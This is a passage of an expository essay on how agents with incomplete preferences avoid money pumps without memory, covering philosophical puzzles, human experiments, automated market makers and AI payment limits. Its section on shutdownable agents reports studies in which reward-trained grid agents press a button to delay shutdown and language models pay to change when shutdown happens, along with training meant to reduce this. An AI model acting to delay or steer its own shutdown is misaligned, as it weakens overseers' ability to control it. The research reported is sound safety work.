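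Accepting at random doesn't help. If the agent might make all three swaps, a patient dealer can still lead it from A2 to A1, and if it might refuse any of them, it might miss a gain. A completion doesn't help either. If it ranks B1 at least as high as A2, it must rank B2 above A1, so the agent will refuse the second dealer's first offer. With only two steps on each ladder, a designer can tie the two lower items and get both gains, but with three steps no set of ties works.

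An agent with memory can do better against these three dealers. Suppose it accepts any item that is no worse than its current holding or anything it has given up. It reaches A3 with the first dealer and B3 with the second. With the third, it trades A2 for B1, pays a cent for B2, and then refuses A1 because it once had A2. It ends with B2, which is no worse than anything it has held. Apart from its spending, it has to remember only the highest step it has held on each ladder. Each ladder has four possibilities, including having held none of its items, so four bits are enough for both.

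### What the record costs

The same record can make the agent miss a gain. A fourth dealer might offer B1 for A2, then B2 for B1, then A1 for B2, and finally B3 for A1. The agent with the record refuses A1 and stops at B2, while a stateless agent that accepted every swap would end up with B3.

Thornley's wording allows for this. His rule is about what an agent settles on, so the agent can hold A1 briefly if it knows that B3 comes next. Without that knowledge, it can't tell the fourth dealer from one who makes the same first three offers and stops. Accepting A1 risks a sure loss, and refusing it risks missing a sure gain. The history is the same in both cases, so even with perfect memory the agent can't tell which to do. A record can protect the agent from every sure loss, but to get every sure gain, the agent also needs to know something about the coming offers.

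Somebody also has to maintain the record and keep it accurate. Copies of an agent that trade from the same account need to share it, just as they would need to share a completion. If a dealer deletes the entry for A2, the agent will accept A1 again. If a dealer adds a false entry for A3, an agent that holds A1 will refuse A2, even though A2 is strictly better. A stateless agent has no record to protect, but its acceptance rule still has to be secure.

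### Games on graphs

Mathematicians have studied games in which two players move a token along the arrows of a finite graph forever. Each arrow has a number on it, which one player pays the other, and both care only about the long-run average payment per move. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1979 that each player has a best strategy that depends only on where the token is, so they can play it without remembering earlier moves. If each position stands for a holding and an offer, the theorem suggests that an agent interested only in its average earnings needs no memory.

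A player who has to keep several totals from falling below zero may need memory. Suppose there are two totals, both starting at 1, and the player chooses between two loops on each lap. The first loop adds 2 to one total and takes 1 from the other, and the second loop does the reverse. A player without memory always takes the same loop, so one total falls below zero on the second lap. Alternating between the loops keeps both totals safe, and the player has to remember only which loop came last. Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues studied games with several totals in 2010 and showed that a player who can win a game in which no total may ever fall below zero needs only a finite amount of memory.

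An agent with incomplete preferences is in a similar position because it has several rankings to satisfy. A single score can guide an agent with one ranking, but the example of the two ladders shows that no single score captures every gain when there are two rankings.

The analogy is loose in several ways. Payments in the graph games add up, whereas a trading agent cares about what it ends up with. A long-run average also ignores any single loss, so an agent that swapped A for A- once and never traded again would lose nothing by this measure. Most importantly, players in these games know the whole graph and can see where they are in it. A stateless rule could do as well as any other rule against any one of the ladder dealers, but the agent needs a single rule for all of them and can't see which one it faces. This makes it more like the absent-minded driver, and the 1979 theorem doesn't cover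 players who can't tell two positions apart.

### Safe choices without an ordering

The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden asked in 2001 whether the threat of money pumps justifies the usual consistency requirements on choice. They formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement called maximal opportunism, which, as the name suggests, concerns taking opportunities to gain. They showed that behaviour can meet both requirements while violating all the standard consistency assumptions. Maximal opportunism implies choices that fit a complete ordering and satisfy the sure-thing principle only if two further conditions hold. Under this principle, roughly, if you would choose one option over another whichever way an uncertain event turned out, you should choose it before you know the outcome.

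So avoiding money pumps and taking opportunities are not enough to produce an ordering. This matters for agents with memory, whose answers depend on the past. With the two ladders, an agent that started with B2 accepts A1, but one that used to have A2 refuses the same swap. No ordering of the six items requires both answers. If this behaviour is invulnerable and maximally opportunistic, at least one of the further conditions must exclude it. A designer who wants to use memory would then need a reason other than safety from pumps to accept that condition.

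Even an agent with very little memory can make choices that look inconsistent but do no harm. *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a person who goes through a list and in effect applies the strict-improvement rule to each alternative in turn. This person ends with A3 if the list is A2, B1, A3, but with B1 if the list is B1, A2, A3. The result depends on the order, but neither result is worse than any other item on the list.

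### The holiday puzzle

Many philosophers doubt that a past option can be a reason for anything. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality applies to each action separately and so doesn't demand resoluteness. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to how these arguments use separability. One reply in the discussion concedes that the assumption is unrealistic, but says nobody has devised a more complex theory that everyone accepts.

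In a puzzle from Brian Hedden, box A contains tickets for a safari and box B contains tickets for a scuba diving holiday. You can't compare the two holidays, and adding $50 to either wouldn't make you prefer it. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take one box. Suppose you put the money in box A. Taking box B on Tuesday then seems permissible, because you don't prefer a safari with $50 to scuba diving without it. But you would go scuba diving without the $50, when you could have had both by putting the money in box B.

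In *Pick the sugar*, the philosopher Seamus Bradley identifies three claims that can't all be true: preferences can be incomplete, any option is permissible if you prefer nothing else to it, and taking the box without the money is impermissible. Hedden seems to give up the third, because he holds that what is rational for you to do depends only on your current state of mind, so Monday's choice is irrelevant unless it has changed that state. The philosopher Adam Elga similarly finds it odd that the same choice on Tuesday should face different requirements depending on how you arrived at it.

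Bradley gives up the second claim instead. He borrows a distinction between choosing an option for a reason and merely picking one, as you might with identical soup cans. When options are incomparable, your preferences don't determine what to do, so you need some way of picking. He proposes that putting the money in box A commits you to picking consistently later, even if you made no plan and didn't know you would face another choice. On Tuesday you have to pick somehow, and your preferences give you no reason not to honour the commitment. He compares this to regular exercise, where you may have no strong reason to exercise on a particular Tuesday but you benefit from the policy.

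Bradley supports his proposal by treating each possible completion of your preferences as an adviser. On Monday, every adviser rejects scuba diving without the money, because scuba diving with the money is better. By Tuesday, some recommend it, because they wanted the money in box B and scuba diving alone is now the best they can get. At least one adviser still favours the safari with $50, so honouring the commitment never goes against all of them.

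This doesn't fully answer those who think the past is irrelevant. Bradley says that separability still applies to choosing and that only picking depends on history, but a critic could insist that separability should apply to picking too. He also leaves open how strong a commitment is and when it lapses. His strongest argument is that someone who picks this way never gives up free money. A designer can accept that argument without deciding whether a person who takes the other box is irrational.

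An agent without memory can pass the puzzle by always taking the box with the money, since it can see which box that is. This rule treats the two holidays as tied, and the two ladders show why such a tie can't be extended to every case. A person who remembers Monday also has more freedom. If someone offers them a safari with $50 or scuba diving, with no earlier choice, they can pick either.

Other philosophers suggest settling on one completion at the first choice and following it from then on. Bradley objects that this excludes compromises. Suppose one ranking gives three options scores of 10, 7 and 8, and another gives them 7, 10 and 8. The third option is never more than 2 points below the best, but it isn't the best on either ranking or on any weighted average of the two. An agent that follows one of these rankings or averages therefore never takes the third option when all three are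 available, though an agent that keeps its preference gaps and remembers its past options may.

*Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) also allows that agents who consider their past decisions may avoid money pumps, and refers to Mandler's discussion in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005).

### The defences compared

The first six rows of the table apply to an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences that can always keep its current holding. The last three apply to the three-item cycle with all three items available, where the test of missed sure gains does not help.

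| Defence | What the agent must know | Can it suffer a sure loss? | Can it miss a sure gain? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-improvement rule | Its holding and the offer | No | Yes, if it must first accept something incomparable | All swaps between incomparable items |
| Completion chosen in advance | Its holding, the offer and a stored ranking | No | Yes, if the ranking doesn't suit the offers | The freedom to leave options unranked |
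| Policy chosen in advance | Its holding, the offer and what is likely to come | Not if it knows the offers and can tell its choices apart | Not under the same conditions | Learning from earlier offers |
| Record of past options, without foresight | Its holding, the offer and the best options it has turned down | No | Yes, if it must first accept something worse than a past option | Temporary steps down, and the effort of keeping the record |
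| Caprice Rule | Its past options and the coming offers | Not if it knows the offers | Not if it knows the offers | The effort of comparing whole series of trades |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | Its past and remaining plans, and the coming offers or their probabilities | Not if it knows the offers | Not if it knows the offers | The effort of storing and comparing plans |
| Cycle: two banned swaps | Its holding and the offer | No | Test doesn't apply | Any improvement on two of the three items |
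| Cycle: minimum margin | Its holding, the offer and the price | Yes, through free swaps | Test doesn't apply | Fairly priced improvements |
| Cycle: record of items given up | Its holding, the offer and the items it has given up | No | Test doesn't apply | A second swap that it would prefer to make |

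## Experiments with people and trained agents

The defences compared above protect an agent that follows its rule exactly and has fixed preferences. People and trained AI systems may depart from their rules, and their preferences may change. Experiments can show how often they choose inconsistently and what reduces the inconsistency.

### Pumping people in the laboratory

Many people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, which economists call a preference reversal. Suppose one ticket almost certainly pays $4 and another pays $16 about a third of the time. Someone picks the safe ticket when offered a choice, but values the risky ticket at $5 and the safe one at $3.50. A dealer can sell them the risky ticket for $5, let them exchange it for the safe one, and buy that back for $3.50. They then have no ticket and $1.50 less than before.

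Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien used pumps of this kind on people in an experiment published in 1985, as did Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu in one published in 1990. In both experiments, people's choices and prices became less inconsistent once the inconsistency had cost them money.

A stateless agent can't learn this way. A person can learn without recalling each round, as long as the losses lower the price they will pay for the long shot. But resetting an agent undoes that kind of change too, so it trades in the tenth round exactly as it did in the first. Only its designer can learn from the loss, by running the pump in testing and then rewriting the acceptance rule. The most useful human data for predicting how such an agent would trade come from the first round, before anyone has lost anything.

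### Letting people decline

Some contradictions may arise because an experimenter makes people choose between things they can't compare. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with five headsets that had similar prices but different features. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

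At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, out of a starting sum of £7 or £8. Winners who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

The analysis covers 282 subjects. Among the 154 who could defer, 71% made choices without cycles, compared with 57% of the 128 who had to choose. The difference is statistically significant only when the two experiments are combined.

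Much of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass the same test. Almost no random chooser passes on all 26 menus, but about 10% pass on the menus where the other group made a choice. The correction shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4. In another experiment, which used pairs of lotteries, allowing people to defer made no overall difference to consistency.

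The results from a personality questionnaire are more persuasive. Among subjects who had to choose, 70% of the most decisive third avoided cycles, but only 47% of the least decisive third did. When subjects could defer, the figures were 72% and 78%. So being able to defer seems to have helped the least decisive subjects.

Only 54 of the 154 subjects used that permission, and they did so on about half of their menus. For 81% of them, the model that best explained their answers was one in which a person chooses an item only if they prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. One subject chose each of two headsets over the same two rivals, but declined to choose whenever the menu included both of those headsets.

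This model resembles the strict-improvement rule, under which an agent also acts only on a clear preference. But subjects who declined in this experiment postponed a choice, whereas a trader who declines keeps what they have. The subjects also did not face a dealer and could remember their earlier answers. The experiment therefore supports the rule less than it supports an assumption behind it, that a chooser can often tell when it has no preference.

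Practice also helped the people who had to choose. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each further menu, although nobody told them they had made a mistake. Leaving out everyone's first five choices narrows the uncorrected gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. An agent that starts afresh at each menu would not improve like this.

Some people respond to a hard comparison by choosing at random. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which subjects chose between bets with known and unknown odds or left the choice to a random device. Half of the subjects used the device more than once. In a follow-up, about half of these repeat users would never pay to use it, which suggests that they had no preference between the bets. About a third would always pay, so they may have liked randomizing for its own sake.

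### Training agents to choose at random

Under Thornley's proposal for AI agents that don't resist shutdown, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to choose randomly how long to run.

Each agent moves around a small grid and collects coins. In the main example, a run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. The best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one. An agent rewarded only for coins learns to press the button almost every time.

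The new reward function pays less for a run length that the agent has already chosen often. It divides the value of the coins the agent collects by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and then multiplies the result by

0.9^(N − (i − 1)/2),

where i is the position of the current run in a series of 64, and N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length. If the first run was long, the multiplier for the second is about 0.95 for another long run and 1.05 for a short one. After ten long runs in a row, the multipliers are 0.59 and 1.69.

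An agent that remembered its earlier runs would do best by alternating between the two lengths, and would earn about 2.05 over two runs if it always collected the best coin. But these agents see only their position, which coins are left and whether the button is still there. They can't tell the second run from the first, so they must use the same probabilities in both, like the absent-minded driver. Always choosing the same length earns about 1.95 over the two runs, while choosing each length half the time earns just over 2.00.

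Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes this reward chooses all available lengths equally often and collects the most valuable coins possible at each length. The training works because the agents have no memory of earlier runs; with memory, they could vary the length of their runs without choosing at random.

The researchers trained ten agents with each reward function and measured how evenly they chose between the two lengths, on a scale from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split. Agents with the new reward scored 0.99, and those rewarded only for coins scored 0.20. Agents with the new reward collected slightly less of the coin value available at their chosen length, 90% compared with 94% for the others.

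In another grid, the researchers stopped adjusting for the best coin at each length and varied the value of one of the two coins. The evenness score stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between a tenth of the other and ten times as much. However, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, so an agent can score above 0.5 while strongly favouring one length.

An indifferent agent might also choose at random, so the researchers considered whether slightly improving one option makes agents choose it consistently. In one grid, agents consistently took a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1 on long runs, but chose at random between a long run with the better coin and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, they chose at random between long and short runs that each offered a coin worth 1. An agent that did all of this would have incomplete preferences. But the researchers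 trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent faced all these choices.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. With two standard training algorithms, the new reward produced evenness scores of 0.75 and 0.77 on the test grids, while the ordinary reward produced scores of 0. Agents trained with the new reward also collected 74% of the available coin value, compared with 67% and 64% for those trained with the ordinary reward. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

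These agents see how the current run began as well as its present state, because the reward depends on which run lengths were available at the start. They therefore have a little history within a run, but no record of earlier runs.

### From grids to language models

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the same reward to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one prompt, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default running time and produce a memo that scores 7 or 6, or request extra time and produce one that scores 10 or 8.

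Before training, Qwen gave the longer options an average probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, on 500 prompts about new kinds of task, the figures were 49% and 50%, and both models almost always avoided the worse result at each length. In each case a single model makes all the choices and splits them almost evenly, even though the scores vary from prompt to prompt. This is better evidence of incomplete preferences than the results from the separate agents in the grids.

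The researchers also tested whether the models would accept lower scores to influence when shutdown happens. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would give a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, which would give a score of 9. It can change the chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers both scores by 1. The change raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, although it makes the speech worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

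After training, Qwen's average probability of paying had fallen from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 0.6% for Qwen and from 53% to zero for Llama. If an operator always used the model's most likely answer, the model would therefore almost never pay, but it would also stop choosing at random between lengths. If the operator samples the model's answers instead, a dealer who can repeat an offer that the model accepts 30% of the time will need between three and four attempts on average to succeed.

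Llama overgeneralized from its training and became less likely to influence shutdown, even in control prompts where doing so required no sacrifice or improved the result at every length. A trading agent with this habit would miss gains, as would one that refuses every unfamiliar swap.

Even an agent that never paid to change its running time could lose to the souring pump, because both swaps are free. Let A be a long run with a score of 10, B a short run with a score of 7, and A- a long run with a score of 8. If the agent accepts each swap between lengths half the time and gets each offer once, it will go from A to B to A- a quarter of the time. A dealer who can repeat the offers will need to make four on average. Thornley's rule of refusing anything worse than a past option would prevent this loss, but the agent would need a record of its past options when it trades, and its training depends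 on withholding that record from it.

### Measuring language models' preferences

Other studies measure the preferences that language models already have. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) reports how several Llama models chose between gambles. Each model faced 30 tests of transitivity, covering five sets of gambles and six ways of asking.

The study applied two standards to answers that vary from one trial to the next. Under weak stochastic transitivity, if a model picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must also pick A over C at least half the time. The other standard requires the answers to fit a mixture of consistent rankings, so the model may use a different ranking on each trial. The Llama models failed the mixture standard more often. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the eleven violations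 and was the only model to violate both standards at once.

A stateless agent can meet both standards and still lose money. One example is the earlier agent that redraws its ranking every session, placing B above A+, between A+ and A, or below A with equal probability. Each answer fits a consistent ranking, so the agent meets the mixture standard. It also picks A+ over B two thirds of the time, B over A two thirds of the time, and A+ over A every time, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. Yet a dealer who waits for the right sessions can trade it from A+ to B and then to A.

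*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results on how models divide money between investments. They broadly support treating language models as agents with stable, measurable preferences. But models from different labs chose materially different portfolios from the same options, so an operator who switched labs between sessions would in effect change how the agent ranks its options partway through trading.

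The researchers also fine-tuned an open model towards preset levels of risk tolerance, and its choices matched the targets closely. A designer might be able to install a completion the same way. Resetting the conversation wouldn't erase it, because it would be part of the model. The designer would still have to check that the model applied the ranking to unfamiliar items as reliably as it did to investments.

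### A test with the history removed

None of these experiments offers a language model a series of trades while hiding its earlier trades from it. To run such a test, an experimenter would first have to find items that the model can't rank. They could ask it many times to choose between A and B, A+ and B, and A- and B, using a new conversation for each question and varying the order of the options in case the model favours the first one.

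The experimenter could then run the souring pump, the sweetening pump and the three-item cycle under four conditions, with or without a record of earlier trades and with or without the strict-improvement rule. Without a record, each offer would come in a new conversation that gives only the current holding, the offered item and the price. Comparing the two conditions without a record would show how much the rule protects a stateless model. The sweetening pump is needed as well as the souring pump because a model that refuses every trade never suffers a sure loss.

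The result would also depend on whether the experimenter states the rule in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it, or has a separate program accept a swap only when the model reports a strict preference for the offered item. The program can't correct mistaken reports. Suppose the model mistakenly reports that it prefers B to A one time in twenty, and A- to B equally often. A dealer who can repeat each offer would complete the souring pump after 40 offers on average, even though the program applied the rule correctly every time.

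The program could avoid this by asking for each comparison once and storing the answer. The stored answers would form a fixed acceptance rule, which the experimenter could check for loops before trading starts. Without stored answers, a short test could miss a serious weakness. If 300 single attempts at the souring pump all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a dealer who could keep restarting would need about 100 attempts on average to succeed.

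## Fixed trading rules in use: automated market makers and payment limits

Some stateless traders already handle large sums. An automated market maker, for example, is a program that always offers to buy or sell at prices it calculates from its current inventory. It keeps no record of who traded with it or in what order, so anyone who found a profitable loop of trades could repeat it until the program ran out of money. Its designers prevent such loops with a score like the one in the loop theorem.

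### Hanson's logarithmic rule

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if a particular event happens, and the share prices serve as forecasts. Many of these markets attract too few traders to work well, so an organiser may fund an automated market maker, a program that will trade with anyone. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes one whose entire internal state is its inventory.

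Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, explain the version that is easiest to program. Suppose exactly one of N outcomes will happen, and traders hold qᵢ shares in outcome i. The program calculates a cost function, which for Hanson's rule is

C(q) = b log(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(q_N/b)).

It charges each trader the amount by which the trade raises C, or pays the trader the amount by which the trade lowers C. The organiser chooses b, and a larger b makes each trade move prices less.

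With two outcomes, b = 100 and no shares sold, a Yes share costs 50 cents. Someone who buys 50 shares pays $28.09 in total, and the price rises to 62 cents. Selling them back returns C to its starting value, so the trader receives $28.09. In any longer series of trades, the intermediate values of C cancel, and the payments add up to the last value minus the first. The payments therefore sum to zero whenever a series restores the original inventory. In the loop theorem's terms, −C is a score, and the program always trades at exactly the change in it.

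The program can still lose money when the outcome becomes known. If traders have paid $431.36 for 500 Yes shares and the answer is yes, they collect $500 and the organiser loses $68.64. The loss can never exceed 100 log 2, or $69.31, however many shares people buy. For N outcomes with equal starting prices, the limit is b log N. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that this limit holds even if the traders are perfectly informed. The organiser can set aside the maximum loss on the first day as the price of the forecast.

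Having no profitable loops doesn't guarantee a limit on losses. A program that always traded at 50 cents would have no profitable loops, but someone who knew the outcome could buy any number of shares worth $1 each at half their value. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) derives the limit of b log N for the logarithmic rule and shows that another cost function of the same general type has no limit.

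Chen and Pennock also describe each of these market makers as keeping its expected utility constant instead of trying to raise it. Hanson's rule corresponds to a particular utility function.

### Changing the rule between trades

A cost function gives this protection only while it stays the same. Suppose a trader buys the 50 Yes shares for $28.09 and the organiser then lowers b from 100 to 50. The program will now pay $31.01 for the same shares, so the trader makes almost $3 without risk. If the organiser keeps switching between the two values, the trader can repeat this indefinitely. An agent that redraws its ranking in every session has the same weakness.

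Organisers have good reason to vary b, since busy and quiet markets suit different values. Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, combine several cost functions and shift the weight on each as trading conditions change. They add a fee to each trade, equal to the most that the change in weights could lower the combined cost function at any inventory. They prove that this prevents riskless profits and keeps the organiser's worst loss limited. However, the fee may make very small trades not worthwhile. The market maker also has to store its weights, which depend on earlier trading, so it is no longer strictly stateless.

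### The constant-product rule

Automated market makers are also common on blockchains, where they exchange one cryptoasset for another. Investors called liquidity providers supply a pool of both assets and share the trading fees. Uniswap v2, a well-known example, runs on fewer than a thousand lines of code, which nobody can change once the program is running. These details come from *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022).

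Uniswap v2 uses the constant-product rule. Apart from fees, every trade must leave the product of the pool's two holdings unchanged. A pool with 100 X and 100 Y has a product of 10,000. If a trader pays in 25 X, the pool has 125 X and must keep 80 Y, so it pays out 20 Y. If the trader then returns the 20 Y, the pool has 100 Y again and pays back the 25 X.

The pool's possible holdings can be completely ranked by their product. 125 X and 80 Y rank equal to 100 X and 100 Y, while 125 X and 79 Y rank lower. No series of permitted trades can leave the pool with less of one asset and no more of the other, because that would lower the product.

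*Improved Price Oracles* (2020) calls a market maker like this path independent because what it does next depends only on its current reserves, not on how it reached them. *The Geometry of Constant Function Market Makers* (2023) expresses the same idea using a fixed set of reserves that trades can reach.

Fees usually break path independence, but they don't endanger the pool. Suppose the pool charges 1% of whatever a trader pays in and sets the fee aside for the liquidity providers. The trader now gets 19.84 Y for the 25 X, and then 24.55 X for the 19.84 Y, losing 0.45 X on a round trip that was free without the fee. Voronin, Vlasov and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Path-Independent Fees*, find that a pool with fees can be path independent only if the combined fee factor depends solely on the current product of the pool's holdings.

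### Trading at stale prices

The constant-product rule does not use the assets' prices elsewhere. Suppose X and Y trade one for one on other exchanges, and the price of X there then rises to 1.5625 Y while the pool's quote stays the same. An arbitrageur, who profits from price differences between markets, can pay in 25 Y and take out 20 X, which sell elsewhere for 31.25 Y, a profit of 6.25 Y.

The pool now holds 80 X and 125 Y, worth 250 Y at the new price. Without the trade, its holdings would have been worth 256.25 Y. The pool has suffered a sure loss at market prices, although there was no loop and the product stayed the same.

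Now suppose the outside price falls back to 1 Y. The arbitrageur buys 20 X elsewhere for 20 Y and exchanges them for 25 Y from the pool, making another 5 Y. The pool again has 100 X and 100 Y, so it is no worse off than when it started, but the arbitrageur has made 11.25 Y in total. In this case the pool has missed a gain of that amount, which it would have earned by selling 20 X and buying them back at outside prices.

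Milionis and colleagues call this shortfall loss-versus-rebalancing. It compares the pool with a strategy that buys and sells the same amounts of X at the same times, but at outside prices. The more familiar measure, impermanent loss, usually compares the pool with the assets it started with. When the price returns to its starting point, impermanent loss is zero, so it doesn't include the 11.25 Y shortfall.

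They derive a formula by considering a very small change in price, from P to P + dP. The pool sells a small amount dx of X at an average price halfway between the two, while the outside market would pay the full P + dP. The shortfall is therefore dx·dP/2. Since dx is itself proportional to dP, the loss grows with the square of the price change. If σ is the volatility of the price and x(P) is the amount of X the pool holds at price P, the pool loses money at the rate

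(σ²P²/2) |x′(P)|.

For a constant-product pool whose product is L², x(P) = L/√P and the pool is worth 2L√P. Substituting these gives a loss of Lσ²√P/4 per unit of time, which is σ²/8 of the pool's value, so doubling the volatility would quadruple the loss. At a daily price volatility of 5%, the pool loses 0.03125% of its value a day, or $31,250 for a pool worth $100 million.

Other fixed rules lose money at different rates. If a rule keeps 80% of the pool's value in X and 20% in Y, the rate falls from 0.125σ² to 0.08σ². Uniswap v3 lets liquidity providers offer their assets only within a chosen price range. This requires less money, but the loss inside the range stays the same, so the loss per dollar can be very large if the range is narrow.

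The formula assumes that arbitrageurs pay no fees, trade continuously and can sell any amount elsewhere without moving the price. Fees and other costs would reduce their profits, and the fees also compensate the liquidity providers. Milionis and colleagues compared the fees with the providers' estimated loss to arbitrageurs in Uniswap v2's pool of ether and USDC, a coin pegged to the dollar. From August 2021 to July 2022, the fees exceeded that loss by an amount equal to an annual return of about 8%. The pool's overall return was still −6.2%, because losses from changes in the price of ether outweighed that gain.

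A pool with a perfect memory of its own trades would still have this problem, because a change in the outside price doesn't affect that record until somebody trades. The pool needs the current price, which some newer designs supply through a data feed. But each update changes the pricing rule, which lets traders exploit the pool in the same way as changing b does. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) shows that a trader can profit by trading both before and after an update. In one idealised example without fees, they could take the pool's entire value. A fee reduces the profit because the trader has to pay it twice.

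### The Balancer exploit

A sound formula doesn't protect a pool if the program calculates it wrongly. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer, a system of automated market makers, and took more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Balancer's own post-mortem put the amount stolen at $121.1 million, of which emergency measures protected or recovered $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*.

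Estimates of the total loss vary, partly because the attack also affected other projects that had copied Balancer's code. CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* puts the combined initial loss at about $130 million, with about $113 million of it from Balancer itself. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the combined loss at more than $125 million.

Balancer's affected pools used a more complicated formula than the constant product, but they also relied on a quantity that trades were not supposed to reduce. BlockSec traces the error to inconsistent rounding between two steps in the code, one that scaled amounts up and one that scaled them down. The program therefore miscalculated the protected quantity and mispriced the token that represents a share of the pool. According to the developers, as reported in ForkLog's *Balancer Team Identifies Cause of $128 Million Hack*, small discrepancies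 accumulated over a series of swaps.

A small constant-product pool shows why the direction of rounding matters. Suppose the pool holds 100 X and 100 Y and trades only whole units. Someone pays in 1 X, and the exact payout is about 0.99 Y. If the program rounds down, it pays nothing and the product rises to 10,100. If it rounds up, it pays 1 Y and has 101 X and 99 Y left, so the product falls to 9,999. This drop is tiny, but a score protects a trader only if no trade lowers it. A stateless program also cannot detect when its small errors all favour the same person.

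The standard precaution is to always round in the pool's favour. Trail of Bits warns that this rule is no longer enough to catch unusual cases. It recommends writing down all the quantities that trades must preserve and testing the code against them, including with fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A designer can check every loop in a three-item cycle by hand, but a pool has far too many possible inventories for that, so tests can miss an error.

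Trail of Bits also recommends monitoring and secondary controls. One possible control is a limit on how much can leave a pool in a day. It would contain the damage from an unforeseen error, but it would require keeping a running total of withdrawals.

### Limits on what an AI agent can buy

People who let AI agents shop for them can also use fixed limits, which the agent itself doesn't have to enforce. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules for proving that a person authorised an agent's purchase. More than 60 firms supported its launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The payments company Eco dates the release of version 0.2 to April 2026. AP2 was still in early pilots in July 2026, according to *AP2*, a guide from the software company Lumar.

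AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away. The agent drafts open mandates, which list the constraints a purchase must meet. The user approves them through a trusted interface that must not rely on a language model. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs closed mandates for that exact purchase and presents them with the open ones. The seller must use deterministic code to check the purchase against the constraints, and the company that supplies the payment credentials must use it to check the payment.

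The specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker, so a separate program checks its purchases. If a dealer talks the agent into a bad purchase, that program can still enforce the payment limits, but it can't detect a bad purchase that falls within them.

Many useful limits need no history. The program needs only the mandate, the proposed purchase and a clock to check that the seller is on an approved list, the price is below a ceiling and the mandate hasn't expired. AP2 recommends setting the expiry as early as the task allows.

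These limits apply to each purchase separately. Under a $20 ceiling, an agent that makes one purchase in each of 500 sessions can spend $10,000 without breaking the limit. The ceiling doesn't stop a money pump either. An agent with cyclic preferences over three options that pays $1 per swap stays under the ceiling but loses $3 each time it goes around the cycle.

A trading rule can limit the total loss only if something changes with each trade. Hanson's market maker has no spending counter, but its total loss is limited because each sale changes its inventory and so raises the price of the next share. The $20 ceiling stays the same however much the agent has already bought, so it doesn't limit the total.

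| Limit | What the checker needs | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sellers | The seller's identity | Any number of purchases from those sellers |
| $20 per purchase | The price | $10,000 over 500 purchases |
| Expiry after one hour | A clock | Any number of purchases within the hour |
| One purchase per mandate | A record of used mandates | More purchases if the user signs more mandates |
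| $200 in total | A running total | Wasting up to $200 |

AP2 does include one rule that requires a record. After presenting an open mandate, the agent must not present another until it receives a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The rule is meant to stop the agent from using one approval for several purchases. An agent that starts afresh in each session can't follow this rule on its own, because it doesn't know what it has already presented. Its operator would have to store that information, or the company supplying the credentials would have to refuse a mandate that had already led to a purchase.

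A total budget needs a counter outside the agent, where resetting the agent won't erase it. A single seller can't easily keep this count because it sees only its own sales. Under AP2, agents are also supposed to show each checker only the parts of an open mandate that the checker needs. A company that handles all of the agent's payments could keep the total by adding up the amounts on the payment receipts that AP2 requires.

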